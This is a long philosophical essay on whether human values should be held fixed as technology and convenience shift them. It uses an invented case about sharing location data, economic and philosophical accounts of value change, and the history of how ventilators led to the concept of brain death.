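# Should Human Values Be Treated as Fixed When Technology and Convenience Shift Them?

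## What would it mean to treat a value as fixed?

New tools change what people do, and over time they can change what people expect of one another and care about. Privacy is the usual example. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) cite the scholar Alan Westin, who worried in the late 1960s that the technology of the day was making surveillance seem normal. Whether any human values should stay fixed through such change is a question for moral philosophy, but it also matters to engineers, who increasingly try to design products around their users' values. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) observes that this becomes much harder if those values change after the product is built.

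In an invented but ordinary case, Hanna buys her first smartphone in 2010, and a map app asks to record her location at all times. She refuses, telling a friend that where she goes is none of a company's business and that she would rather get lost now and then. Fifteen years later she lets a transit app follow her all day, because it tells her when to leave the office and saves her a few minutes on the way home. Nobody forced her or argued her out of her old view. Most of her friends share their location as well. When one of them reminds her of what she used to say, she laughs. She isn't sure whether she has changed her mind or just stopped bothering.

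Observers of the wider trend are no more certain than Hanna. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024) describes two opposite readings, one that surveillance technology and convenient services have made privacy nearly obsolete, and the other that they have made it more precious than ever.

### Values, preferences and commitments

A value is a standard by which a person or society judges things good or worth pursuing. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory van de Poel considers probably the most influential in psychology, defines values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviour. These beliefs apply across situations, guide people's choices and judgments, and are ranked by importance.

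A value differs from a preference in that it applies beyond a single situation. A preference is a ranking of the options in front of someone, and it depends on what they would give up and what they believe, as well as on their values. Hanna prefers to share her location with this particular app, given how much time it saves her. If she learned that the company sold its records to her insurer, she might switch the app off that evening without any change in her values.

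Societies also have values, and these can differ from what their members privately think. Van de Poel borrows an explanation from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People may follow a norm because they believe everyone else follows and approves of it, even if each of them dislikes it. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting, which is widespread in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso although surveys find low support for it there. In a milder case, each of Hanna's friends may have stopped objecting to being tracked because nobody else seems to object.

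A commitment is a value or rule that someone has resolved to act on even when the disadvantages outweigh the advantages. In 2010 Hanna had a value and a preference that agreed with it, but probably no commitment. Refusing was easy for her, and she had never decided what she would do once it became harder.

Value drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in values that nobody chose or reasoned their way into. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the term more broadly for any change in the values of a person or community, and its topic page adds that drift can be desirable, since people may grow wiser. *Value Drift*, a short entry by Dakara on another forum, is closer to the narrow meaning and describes change "often in ways that weren't originally intended". The narrow meaning is worth keeping because it picks out the changes that people tend to notice only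 afterwards. If Hanna's values have changed at all, the change looks like drift.

Psychologists already treat values as fixed in a limited sense. Schwartz lists ten basic values that he takes to be universal. In his theory, no new values can appear, and people can only rank the ten differently. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with chatbots affect people's priorities, also treats values as enduring but their expression as flexible, with a person's underlying ranking shifting only gradually over the years. But this kind of permanence settles very little, because people live by the ranking. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that ten values can be ranked in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. Privacy could stay on a society's list even if people there always chose convenience over it.

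### What people value and what is valuable

Surveys and histories can track what people believe is good, but a whole society can be wrong about what is good. Suppose a survey found that nine in ten people now share their location without a second thought. We would learn a lot about their values, but the survey would not show that sharing is harmless or that the tenth person is being fussy.

Most research on technology and morality studies only what people believe is good. Danaher and Sætra say explicitly that they examine how technology changes people's understanding of the good and the right, and how people act on that understanding, without judging whether moral truth itself varies across time and place. The literature on technomoral change (change in moral beliefs and practices to which a technology contributes) is therefore compatible with the view that real values never change. Someone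 who believes that privacy is as valuable as it always was can accept every finding that people now value it less, and interpret those findings as showing that people have become less aware of its worth.

Van de Poel argues that a change in people's values may be moral progress, moral regress, neutral, or something nobody yet knows how to judge, perhaps because the technology has created situations with no precedent. He also notes that there is still no systematic account of how to decide which it is. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, finds that philosophers have seldom taken value change seriously, except for the American pragmatist John Dewey. One reason, he suggests, is that changes in what people happen to value seemed too trivial to need a theory, as when someone who loves chocolate ice cream goes on a diet and no longer does.

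### Three senses of "fixed"

Some people who call a value fixed mean that it is valid whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers who are realists about value hold this view. Steinert explains that, for a realist, moral truths are "stance-independent", meaning that they do not depend on anyone's perspective. If a society came to approve of torture, it would be mistaken, and torture would still be unacceptable. Subjectivists hold instead that things have value only because someone takes a favourable attitude towards them, so a change of attitude can change the value.

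Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have proposed a list of such truths, which they call the moral fixed points. *The Moral Fixed Points*, Ingram's reply to them, quotes several. One is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. Another is that killing a fellow person for recreation is wrong "pro tanto", meaning that its wrongness always counts but could in principle be outweighed. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau regard these as conceptual truths, roughly like the truth that bachelors are unmarried. Ingram shares much of their general outlook but doubts this. The examples are very cautious, since each includes a qualification that avoids the hard question. None of them would help Hanna decide how many minutes her privacy is worth.

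A value that is fixed in this sense, valid whatever anyone thinks, may still have different implications as the facts change. If tracking someone is wrong because of the power it gives over that person, how wrong it is depends on who holds the records and what they can do with them, and both have changed since 2010. Validity also doesn't guarantee that people will heed the value, since they can agree that cruelty is always wrong and still be cruel.

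In a more modest sense, a value is fixed if a person holds it constant while working out what else to believe. The philosopher John Rawls made this part of a method he called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method starts from "considered judgments", the moral judgments someone makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also lets the person set aside judgments made with hesitation. The person then looks for general principles that would explain the remaining judgments. The fit is usually imperfect, so the person has to revise some of the judgments or principles.

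Suppose someone is attracted to the principle that a society should do whatever produces the greatest total satisfaction, then notices that it would permit slavery if the masters gained enough. Most people will amend the principle or drop it. In other cases, they may find the principle so convincing that they give up the conflicting judgment instead. They adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree. Rawls called the result narrow if the person has only made their initial opinions consistent. He favoured a wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology and economics. He doubted that anyone could finish this task.

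Some judgments carry more weight than others in this process. Rawls called them fixed points, judgments that people never expect to withdraw, and his example was Abraham Lincoln's remark that "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong." Yet he also called them provisional, since reflection might revise even these. The two descriptions are consistent because a person may be unable to imagine what would change her mind about slavery, and may reject every principle that permits it, without claiming to have shown that no good argument could ever turn up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing is beyond revision in the method's usual, wide form.

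Critics have found faults in the starting point. Someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be confidently and grossly mistaken; many thoughtful people in the ancient world saw nothing wrong with slavery. The wide version helps by exposing the mistake to more arguments, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will correct it. The rule about hesitation can also exclude good judgments. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right views who feels a faint pull towards equality. If he discards every judgment he lacks confidence in, he may throw out his best ones. Hanna risks a smaller loss of the same kind, because Rawls would allow her to ignore whatever hesitant unease she still feels about the app. But her view that tracking is fine would not count as a considered judgment either, because she formed it at a bus stop when she stood to gain five minutes.

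In the remaining sense, which concerns action, a value is fixed when a person no longer asks on each new occasion whether to keep to it. In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, Liberman distinguishes degrees of this. An intention to go to a concert tonight settles the matter for the moment, but tiredness is reason enough to stay in. A resolution is harder to set aside. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month should turn down a friend's excellent wine, though she may reasonably accept champagne from a host who would be deeply offended by a refusal. A vow not to drink would rule out the champagne too.

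The case for treating a question as closed rests on how temptation changes judgment. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's observation that a smoker who gives in has usually come to think smoking is reasonable before she lights the cigarette. Holton therefore holds that a resolution includes a second intention, not to reconsider the first. Liberman agrees that this shift in judgment is a danger but doubts that the second intention prevents it, since whatever tempts someone to smoke will tempt her just as strongly to reconsider. For Hanna, such a resolution would have meant deciding in 2010 that saving time would never count as a reason to let a company follow her, because she could foresee that one day it would seem like a reason.

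Liberman argues that even a vow is rational to make only if it binds until the person gives up the role or outlook behind it, and no longer. In one of her examples, Christina, a young Southern Baptist, vows to abstain from sex before marriage. After years of study, she rejects the teaching and joins a different church. Her vow lapses without being broken, just as a cyclist who moves into the street does not break a rule against riding on the sidewalk.

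A monk's vow of silence can be fixed in one of these senses without being fixed in the others. The monk treats speaking as closed to reconsideration, so he does not ask each morning whether that day's conversation would be worth it. But he need not think that silence is valid whatever anyone thinks, or that other people do wrong when they talk. He need not hold it constant in his reasoning either, and could keep his vow while writing to his abbot to question whether silence does the order any good. If he sees a heavy planter about to fall on someone at prayer, he should obviously shout, and Liberman thinks he may not even break his vow by doing so, because the point of the silence was discipline and a warning is not undisciplined. So a person who intends to keep a value fixed in action also has to know what it was for.

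### The main answers

Some philosophers hold that certain values never change. If privacy is one of them, or follows from one, then Hanna was right in 2010 and should have kept to her old standard, because privacy still matters.

Pragmatists in Dewey's tradition regard values as tools that people develop from past experience and should revise when they prove inadequate in new situations.

Another answer depends on how the change came about. Hanna would have a better claim to her new view if she had weighed the facts without anyone steering her than if she had slid into it a few minutes at a time.

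The last answer is that people should hold a few commitments firm and leave the rest open to change, though they still have to decide which ones to hold firm.

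## When has a value changed, and when only a preference?

People who argue over whether to resist or accept a change in values assume that they can recognise one. Hanna behaves differently from how she did in 2010, but she can't say whether her values have changed, because people can change their behaviour for many reasons while keeping the same values. For example, someone might stop buying strawberries in December but still like them.

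### Constant tastes, changing prices

Economists have a well-developed way of explaining new behaviour without new values. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that people don't argue over tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The title is an old saying, "there is no disputing about tastes", which is usually read to mean that nothing more can be said once a disagreement comes down to tastes. On Stigler and Becker's reading, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

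This works because they use a very broad notion of price. In their model, a household combines goods from the shops with its own time and skill to produce what it wants for its own sake, such as the enjoyment of music. Nobody sells that enjoyment, but it has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce a little more of it. The shadow price falls when records get cheaper or when the listener gets better at listening.

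The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this without assuming that his taste changes. Each hour of listening trains the ear, so the next hour yields more enjoyment for the same effort, and people consume more of what takes less effort to enjoy. With heroin, each dose instead reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more of the drug to reach the same euphoria. If he is unwilling to accept much less euphoria as it becomes harder to reach, he will use more and more heroin while getting less out of it.

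They explain several other apparent changes of taste in the same way. Older people are slow to take up new customs because they have built up skills that suit the old ones and have fewer years left to benefit from learning others. Advertising changes what buyers believe they will get from a product, correctly or not. Followers of fashion want social distinction, and when the neighbours gain some by buying new coats, a person has to buy one too to keep her place.

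All of this could apply to Hanna. She has had years of practice with smartphones, and the apps have improved. If her friends now plan their evenings by checking one another's locations, she sees less of them when she refuses to share hers. She may also be too optimistic about what happens to her records. None of this affects how much she cares about privacy.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They defend it by what it explains, and they call changes of taste a "convenient crutch" for analysts who have got stuck. Their warning is useful, because anyone who claims that a generation has stopped valuing privacy should first check whether privacy now takes more money or effort to protect. But the thesis is weak evidence that values never change, because it explains behavior by skills and beliefs that are often hard to observe separately. An outsider may infer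 that a listener's ear has improved mainly from seeing her listen more. One can also explain away almost any change by defining the constant taste broadly enough, for example by saying that a man who leaves the priesthood to play poker wanted a meaningful life all along.

### Twenty minutes a week

Suppose that Hanna follows a simple rule. She shares her location with a service if

minutes saved per week > w × exposure.

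Exposure is the number of companies that will see her records. The weight she gives to privacy, w, is the number of minutes a week she demands for each of those companies. In 2010 her w is 10 and the exposure is 3, so a service has to save her more than 30 minutes a week before she will use it.

She refuses a service that saves 20 minutes and then accepts one that saves 40. She is applying the same rule, with the same w, to both offers, though a neighbour who saw both decisions might think she had dropped her principles.

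Suppose that in 2025 she accepts a saving of 20 minutes, or four minutes each working day. If she still follows the rule, w times exposure must have fallen below 20. With three companies involved, her w must be below 6.7. If her w is still 10, she must believe that fewer than two companies will see her records. Or both w and exposure may have fallen a little. With a w of 8 and two companies, the threshold is 16 minutes and she accepts, although neither change alone would have been enough.

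Her time may also matter more to her now, perhaps because she has a small child to collect by six. The rule measures privacy in minutes, so the threshold falls if each minute matters more, even if she cares about privacy exactly as much as before. If a minute matters more than one and a half times as much as it used to, losing 20 minutes now is worse for her than losing 30 was then. So Hanna may have accepted because of what she would lose by refusing, what she believes about the exposure, or the weight she gives to privacy, and only a change in that weight would be a change in her values.

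More information would help separate these explanations. Someone could tell Hanna that three companies receive her records. If she had thought it was one, and her w is still 10, she will turn the app off, because 30 minutes is more than 20. If her w has fallen to 6, she will keep it, because 18 is less than 20. One could check whether her time has become more precious by seeing if she also pays more than she used to for taxis and ready meals, which have little to do with privacy.

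But even a fall in w would leave it unclear whether Hanna had come to value privacy less. In this rule, w is the weight privacy has in what she does, and she may think it deserves more.

### Wanting something and thinking it worthwhile

Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) contains two influential accounts of how a person can stand back from her own desires, by the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. He imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving for a drug. One hates the craving and fights it without success. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, acts on it without ever asking himself whether he wants to be moved by it. All three take the drug, but the first two have opposing "second-order volitions", meaning desires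 about which of their desires should move them to act, while the wanton has none.

Hanna could resemble any of the three. She might turn on the app while wishing that four minutes didn't sway her, in which case she still holds her old value but doesn't act on it. She might be glad to have got over her scruples. Or she might never have thought about it, which fits her own suspicion that she just stopped bothering. In that case her old value has lapsed and nothing has replaced it.

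Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. A person could care as little about which of her second-order desires wins as Frankfurt's wanton cares about which of his cravings does, and third-order desires would only add to the competing desires. Frankfurt answers that someone who commits herself decisively to a desire has settled the matter at every higher level, which Watson finds arbitrary. Frankfurt also allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, which makes these volitions a poor guide to values. A teenager may want to crave cigarettes and act on the craving because smoking would look good at parties, without thinking it worthwhile.

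Watson distinguishes desires by where they come from. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no good in it at all. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. Her values move her to act, but so do hunger, anger and the habits of her upbringing. Dewey thought that desire and appraisal belong together, so he would not have separated them so sharply.

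Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One chooses celibacy because he expects it to give him the most fulfilling life, though he sees some good in sex. The other believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work. Only the first gives up something he regards as good. One could likewise ask Hanna whether she loses anything when the app follows her. If she thinks she does, but that getting home on time is worth it, privacy is still one of her values. If she no longer sees any reason to mind, she probably no longer values privacy.

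Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* questions whether people's stated values deserve the special standing Watson gives them. Piper argues that unless people can give persuasive reasons for those values, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. This is a serious problem for judging whether Hanna's values are good, but less of a problem for detecting a change, because an observer can record what she stood by in 2010 and what she stands by in 2025 without endorsing either. A person may also sincerely hold a value that somebody else instilled. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson concedes that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members to be content, might have exactly the second-order volitions Frankfurt asks for, and that his own account has the same difficulty.

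Taylor distinguishes two ways in which people judge their desires. Someone deciding whether to have lunch now or swim first is comparing two pleasures, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. Someone who is tempted to run away but thinks it would be cowardly is judging the desire itself to be unworthy, which Taylor calls strong evaluation. The first person could have both pleasures if the pool stayed open later, but no change of schedule would let the second give in to cowardice and also be brave.

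Taylor gives the example of a man who struggles with overeating. At first the man thinks his appetite degrades him. Then somebody persuades him that the real issues are cholesterol and an early heart attack. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor holds that this is now a different desire, because it is no longer a desire for self-respect.

If that is right, a value can change while preferences and behaviour stay the same, and Hanna could not detect the change with her rule about minutes. A friend of hers might have refused to share his location in 2010 because he found it demeaning to be followed, and might still refuse in 2025, but only because the app drains his battery. Nobody would notice the change until he bought a phone with a better battery and started sharing his location.

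### Four tests

These accounts suggest practical tests, though each can mislead. Hanna could ask herself whether she regrets sharing her location, whether she can give reasons for it, whether she is ashamed of it, and whether she would be willing to limit her own future choices.

Regret is informative because, as Watson points out, some desires colour a person's judgment while they last. She thinks the thing worth having only while she wants it, and is sorry afterwards that she let the desire influence her. Her regret suggests that her values did not change. But to feel this regret, she needs a calm moment after the desire has passed. Someone who drinks too much on Saturday can think about it on Sunday, but Hanna's app is useful every working day, so she is always about to need it again. Hanna might also regret sharing for reasons unrelated to her values. If burglars learned from her records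 when her flat was empty, she would be sorry she had taken the risk, even if she had given privacy the same weight throughout.

Someone who has changed her mind can often explain why, and the explanation may show whether a belief or a value changed. If Hanna says she used to fear that her employer would see the records and has learned that it can't, she has revised a belief. If she says she now thinks it vain for people to hide where they go, that sounds more like a new value. But a fluent person can find reasons for whatever she is already doing, as Holton's smoker does just before lighting up. Inarticulate people can hold firm values, too. Someone who can only say that being followed is creepy may care about privacy more than someone who can argue for it at length. Taylor thinks that people's deepest evaluations are the ones they find hardest to state clearly, and Watson admits that it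 is partly a fiction that most people have worked out a conception of the good life.

Shame fits Taylor's strong evaluation well, since people are rarely ashamed of a mere preference, such as one for the earlier bus. But shame can outlast the value it came from. In one of Watson's examples, a person brought up to avoid divorce at all costs still recoils from it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Taylor likewise describes people who can't help feeling guilty about something they judge, on their most open and careful reflection, to be perfectly all right. Shame can also fade before the value does. When Hanna laughs at what she used to say about tracking, it may be only because everyone at the table does the same thing.

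Willingness to bind oneself can also suggest that a value has survived, but it isn't conclusive. If Hanna asked her brother to lock her phone's location settings with a password, we might naturally conclude that she still valued her privacy but didn't trust herself at the bus stop. Frankfurt's example of a physician shows how this inference can fail. The physician treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he makes that impossible beforehand. An observer who saw only the locked cabinet might think he was trying to get rid of a craving, when he is trying to acquire one. People also bind themselves over small matters, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. And if Hanna doesn't ask for the password, she may still value her privacy but want the map to work in an emergency.

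Since the tests fail for different reasons, several together are better evidence than any one alone. If Hanna regrets nothing, can't think what was ever wrong with tracking, would find her brother's password silly, and keeps the app after learning about the three companies, that is strong evidence that her values have changed since 2010. If she keeps the app but winces when she learns about the companies, and says she would pay for a version that didn't record her, she probably still values privacy but has to give up more to keep it. Many people's answers will fall somewhere in between.

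### Doubts about values themselves

Watson holds that a value must have considerable influence on what someone does, though they need not always act on it. If a supposed value never inclined a person to act, even when the occasion called for it, that would count against her having it. He therefore accepts part of the sceptic's case against Hanna, who gives up her privacy for four minutes a day. The sceptic takes her choices, not what she says, as the only real evidence of what she values. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry went further and held that whatever someone takes an interest in has value for that reason, where interest includes every kind of liking, wanting and seeking. Watson rejects this because it would give value to the squash player's urge.

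Choices can't be the only evidence, however, because nobody can interpret them without knowing what the chooser believed. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, notes that preferences determine behaviour only together with expectations. To infer from Hanna's choice how much weight she gives privacy, an observer has to know how much exposure she expected, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her. Experiments that offer people money for their personal data have the same problem.

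A sceptic could answer that a long series of choices, with the exposure known and the savings varied, would reveal w without any conversation. That may be true, at least for people who are prepared to trade privacy at all. But Frankfurt's delighted addict and his miserable one take the same drug, and an observer who counted only doses could not tell them apart. The miserable one also struggles to stop, and may throw away his supply, visit clinics and tell his friends that he hates what he is doing. If the sceptic counts these actions as choices too, he is using most of the evidence he wanted to exclude.

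A more radical sceptic denies that there is anything in Hanna that could have changed. On this view, she judges particular things to be good or bad on particular occasions, and a "value" such as privacy is only a name that people later give to a series of these judgments. So it makes no sense to worry that her values have drifted.

The description may well be correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A regional accent is nothing more than the way someone pronounces words on particular occasions, yet people often lose their accents, and their relatives can often say roughly when. Anyone who knows a speaker's accent can also guess how she will pronounce a word they have never heard her use. Hanna's old value allowed similar predictions. In 2010 her friends could have guessed what she would say to a shop assistant who wanted her phone number, or to a landlord who wanted a camera in the hallway.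 If they would now guess wrong about the shop and the hallway as well as the app, and neither her beliefs nor what she would lose by refusing explains it, then something in her has changed, and "value" is a reasonable name for it.

The sceptic has a stronger case in doubting that values have precise boundaries. Taylor argues that when people put a vague concern into words, they partly reshape it. Hanna's remark that her movements were none of a company's business may have expressed a dislike of being watched, a distrust of large firms and some pride in finding her own way. Suppose she thinks it over and decides that it was mostly distrust, which she doesn't feel towards this company. One friend might say that her values have changed, and another that she has finally understood what they were. Taylor believes that some such accounts are more truthful than others, so Hanna could be deceiving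 herself. If she isn't, her friends may disagree only about the meaning of "changed".

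## How does technology change what people value?

Between 2010 and 2025, phones improved, Hanna's friends bought them, and at some point she stopped minding the loss of privacy. Nobody had argued with her about it. If her values did change, we need to explain how a device could change them without giving her a reason to.

### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra describe six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. It gives people new options and changes how easy or hard their options are to choose. It makes new relationships possible, and it can change what people in existing relationships expect of each other and who has more power. It can also change how people perceive a situation.

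A new option can create a new obligation. Before there were cars or decent buses, someone invited to one friend's birthday party and another's retirement party on the same evening had to pick one. With a car she can go to both, and she may promise both friends that she will. If she stays home, she can't blame the distance. Technology can also take options away, but usually only because somebody chose to use it that way, as when someone installs an alcohol interlock to keep a drunk driver from starting the engine. Danaher and Sætra conclude that, on balance, technology mostly adds options for society as a whole, though not for each person at each moment.

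Technology can affect people's choices by making existing options easier or riskier. People could always insult strangers, but doing it in person is uncomfortable and risks retaliation. Anonymous comments online removed most of that risk, and many people there stopped being polite. A girl in a strict religious community, by contrast, might once have broken a few rules among friends, but now that they all carry cameras, one of them could film her.

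We can't tell whether people will care more or less about a value just from knowing whether it has become easier or harder to pursue. Danaher and Sætra suggest that realistic fakes and the amount of material online make the truth harder to find. Some people may settle for something easier to get, such as reassurance or a sense of belonging, while others may prize the truth more because it takes work. Danaher and Sætra also hypothesize that technology tends to reduce burdens at first and increase them later. Hanna saves her four minutes today, but whatever she loses by being tracked may take years to show.

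Transport and communications also expand the range of people someone can meet. A gay teenager in a conservative village can move to a city with a large gay community. New forms of contact raise new questions, such as whether it is acceptable to "ghost" someone (stop replying without explanation). Robots and AI systems may also become partners. Danaher has argued that such relationships can be valuable in the way human ones are, but Sætra considers love for a robot deficient because it rests on power and convenience and lacks mutual respect.

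Washing machines are the standard example of changed expectations. According to the economist Jeremy Greenwood, they and other household appliances saved women so much time that many could consider a career. People then came to expect women to have careers. Sceptics reply that people began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Danaher and Sætra don't take sides, and don't need to, because on both accounts the machines changed what family members expected of each other.

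Technology can shift power even between people who barely know each other. Stephen Barley, a sociologist of work, studied American car dealers. Until about 2000, customers had to visit a showroom, where the salespeople knew far more than they did and often lied to hurry them into buying that day. Once customers could compare prices online and hang up on a pushy salesperson, the salespeople became more honest. Their conduct changed, but they may have cared about honesty no more than before and only noticed that lying no longer worked.

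The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that an ultrasound scan presents the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient, so parents who would once have waited for the birth now face decisions about its health. People who already thought of the foetus as a child probably found support for that view in the images, while others may have seen a patient whose condition could justify an abortion.

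A smartphone can work in all six ways at once. Danaher and Sætra's list helps explain how Hanna's values could have changed, but they don't say which mechanism matters most.

### From option to expectation

Convenience can turn an option into an expectation, as mobile phones did with being reachable. When people had only landlines, nobody could phone them once they left the house, and they didn't have to explain why. Danaher and Sætra point out that with mobile phones, people who choose to be unreachable now have to explain themselves.

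The process starts when an option becomes easy enough for many people to take, even if not all of them want it. Suppose five colleagues get phones that make it easy to answer messages in the evening. Ruth enjoys answering them. Omar will answer if at least one colleague does, because he doesn't want to miss anything. Pia will join in if two others do, Tom if three do, and Lena only if all four do. Ruth starts, Omar follows, and soon all five are answering at night, although four of them would prefer that nobody did. If Omar had waited for two colleagues instead of one, only Ruth would be answering.

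Suppose the members of a team all reply to messages quickly, but nobody's values have changed yet. Their manager notices and begins sending questions at nine in the evening that she wants settled by morning. Now anyone who doesn't answer holds up the others. Danaher and Sætra draw on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that when people work towards a shared goal, their expectations of each other become the basis of duties. Those who let the others down attract blame and may feel guilty. Van de Poel adds that people can't easily ignore a social value even if they don't share it, since others may punish them or ask them to justify themselves.

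By this stage Lena needs an excuse, such as a sick child. Wanting a quiet evening is no longer enough, though it would have been a year earlier.

Whether her values have changed depends on why she answers. If she only wants to avoid trouble, she has a new preference, but if she comes to believe that a considerate colleague replies promptly, and thinks less of people who don't, she has a new standard. New recruits may adopt that standard sooner than she does because they never worked under the old arrangement.

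People can resist new expectations. Many now add a line to their emails saying that they don't expect a reply outside office hours, and some countries have forbidden managers to demand one. But nobody needed either measure when employees were out of reach once they went home. Hanna's friends have started to expect her to share her location in the same way. If she switched it off tonight, one of them would probably ask whether something was wrong.

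### The ventilator and the definition of death

A much graver case began with the ventilator, a machine that pumps air into the lungs. Without one, the brain and the heart and lungs depend on each other, so when the brain or the heart and lungs fail, the other soon fails too. *Defining Death Anew* (2025) explains that this is why traditional definitions of death didn't separate the two failures.

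During the Copenhagen polio outbreak of 1952, artificial ventilation halved deaths from the disease, according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*. But ventilators also kept hearts beating in patients whose brains showed no activity, and doctors didn't know what to do with these patients. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, trace the confusion that followed. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of such patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them or rate them or anything". In 1957 anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who replied that defining death was a job for doctors, especially anaesthesiologists. One American newspaper took him to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a person alive, and another that they could stop.

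Transplant surgeons had a related problem, because they needed organs in good condition but could take them only from the dead. Doctors and other experts who met in 1966 could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so just to make transplants easier. In Cape Town the following year, Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, using the heart of a woman with a fatal head injury. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes how his team switched off her ventilator and waited for her heart to stop. A medical examiner pronounced her dead after five minutes without electrical activity in her heart, and the surgeons opened her chest only after that. Even so, the ethicist Robert Truog recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018)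 that heart transplants raised the disturbing question of whether the donors were already dead or the surgeons killed them by removing the heart.

In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". It argued that the existing criteria were obsolete, and that permanently comatose patients were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on people waiting for a bed. According to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, the committee asked doctors to check that the patient didn't respond to anything, didn't move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes. Where possible, doctors were to confirm the diagnosis by recording the brain's electrical activity.

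*Death pluralism* (2023) reports that at least 83 countries now have protocols for determining brain death. In the United States, a 1981 model law adopted the concept without specifying which tests doctors should use, and neurologists were still revising their guidelines in 2023, according to *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* (2024).

Nickel and colleagues quote an observation by the philosopher Jozef Keulartz and his co-authors that the norm against taking organs from anyone who isn't dead stayed the same. The definition of death changed, however. A surgeon who resolved in 1950 never to break that norm could have followed its wording in 1970 while removing organs from a warm body with a beating heart, which he would have considered monstrous in 1950. People who try to hold a value fixed may therefore preserve only its wording.

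### When a value adapts and when a new one appears

Fisher's patients put their doctors in an "indeterminate situation," a term that *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) takes from Dewey. People in such a situation feel that something is wrong before they can say what the problem is. Their unease starts an inquiry in which they try out the values they already have, and those values may change in the process.

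Often people reinterpret a value for one occasion and go no further, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. In their example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is very hungry and would like them all. Justice seems to require two each, but she reflects that Bob is less hungry and that in his place she would be content with one, so she takes three. (They add that it would have made sense to ask Bob.)

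If Jane and many others keep reaching the same conclusion about bread and other goods, a society may come to understand justice as sharing according to need. Van de Poel and Kudina call this value adaptation. The meaning of privacy has probably changed in a similar way. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) notes that people used to think of privacy more in terms of space, such as having a room of one's own, and now commonly define it in terms of data. But Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, made people uncomfortable at the dinner table even when it wasn't recording, which suggests that people still think of privacy partly in terms of space.

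Value emergence occurs when a new value appears that isn't an adaptation of an older one. Van de Poel and Kudina's example is sustainability. The word dates from German forestry in 1713, but people around the world began to judge economic development by its sustainability only in the late twentieth century, after damage from pesticides and industrial disasters.

They don't apply these distinctions to the ventilator, but it is easy to do so. If a doctor and a family in 1955 agreed that caring for a particular patient no longer required the machine, without deciding anything about other patients, that was value dynamism. Once medical committees and legislatures had generalised such judgments into a rule about who counts as alive, respect for life had adapted. Value emergence is harder to find in this history, because nearly everyone involved was trying to work out what an old value required.

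The boundaries between these categories can be unclear, as van de Poel and Kudina admit about another of their cases. Since 2014, Europeans have had a "right to be forgotten", which lets them demand the removal of online material that misrepresents them. This could reflect a new value that opposes the early internet's ideal of remembering everything. But British law has allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind since 1974, so it could also be an old value in a new setting. As with Stigler and Becker's constant tastes, the answer depends on how broadly one describes the old value.

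### What a new concept adds

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) replies to Danaher and Sætra that their list of six mechanisms leaves out the role of concepts. The ventilator let doctors keep a body going after its brain had failed, but left open what they were allowed to do next. The concept of brain death did much to settle that question. Once doctors could describe a patient as brain-dead, they could justify disconnecting her from life support, or removing her organs while her heart still kept them in good condition.

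Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink don't count this as a seventh mechanism, since concepts are involved in the other six. Technology changes what people can do, how they relate to one another or what they notice, and people then use concepts to turn those changes into rights, duties and permissions.

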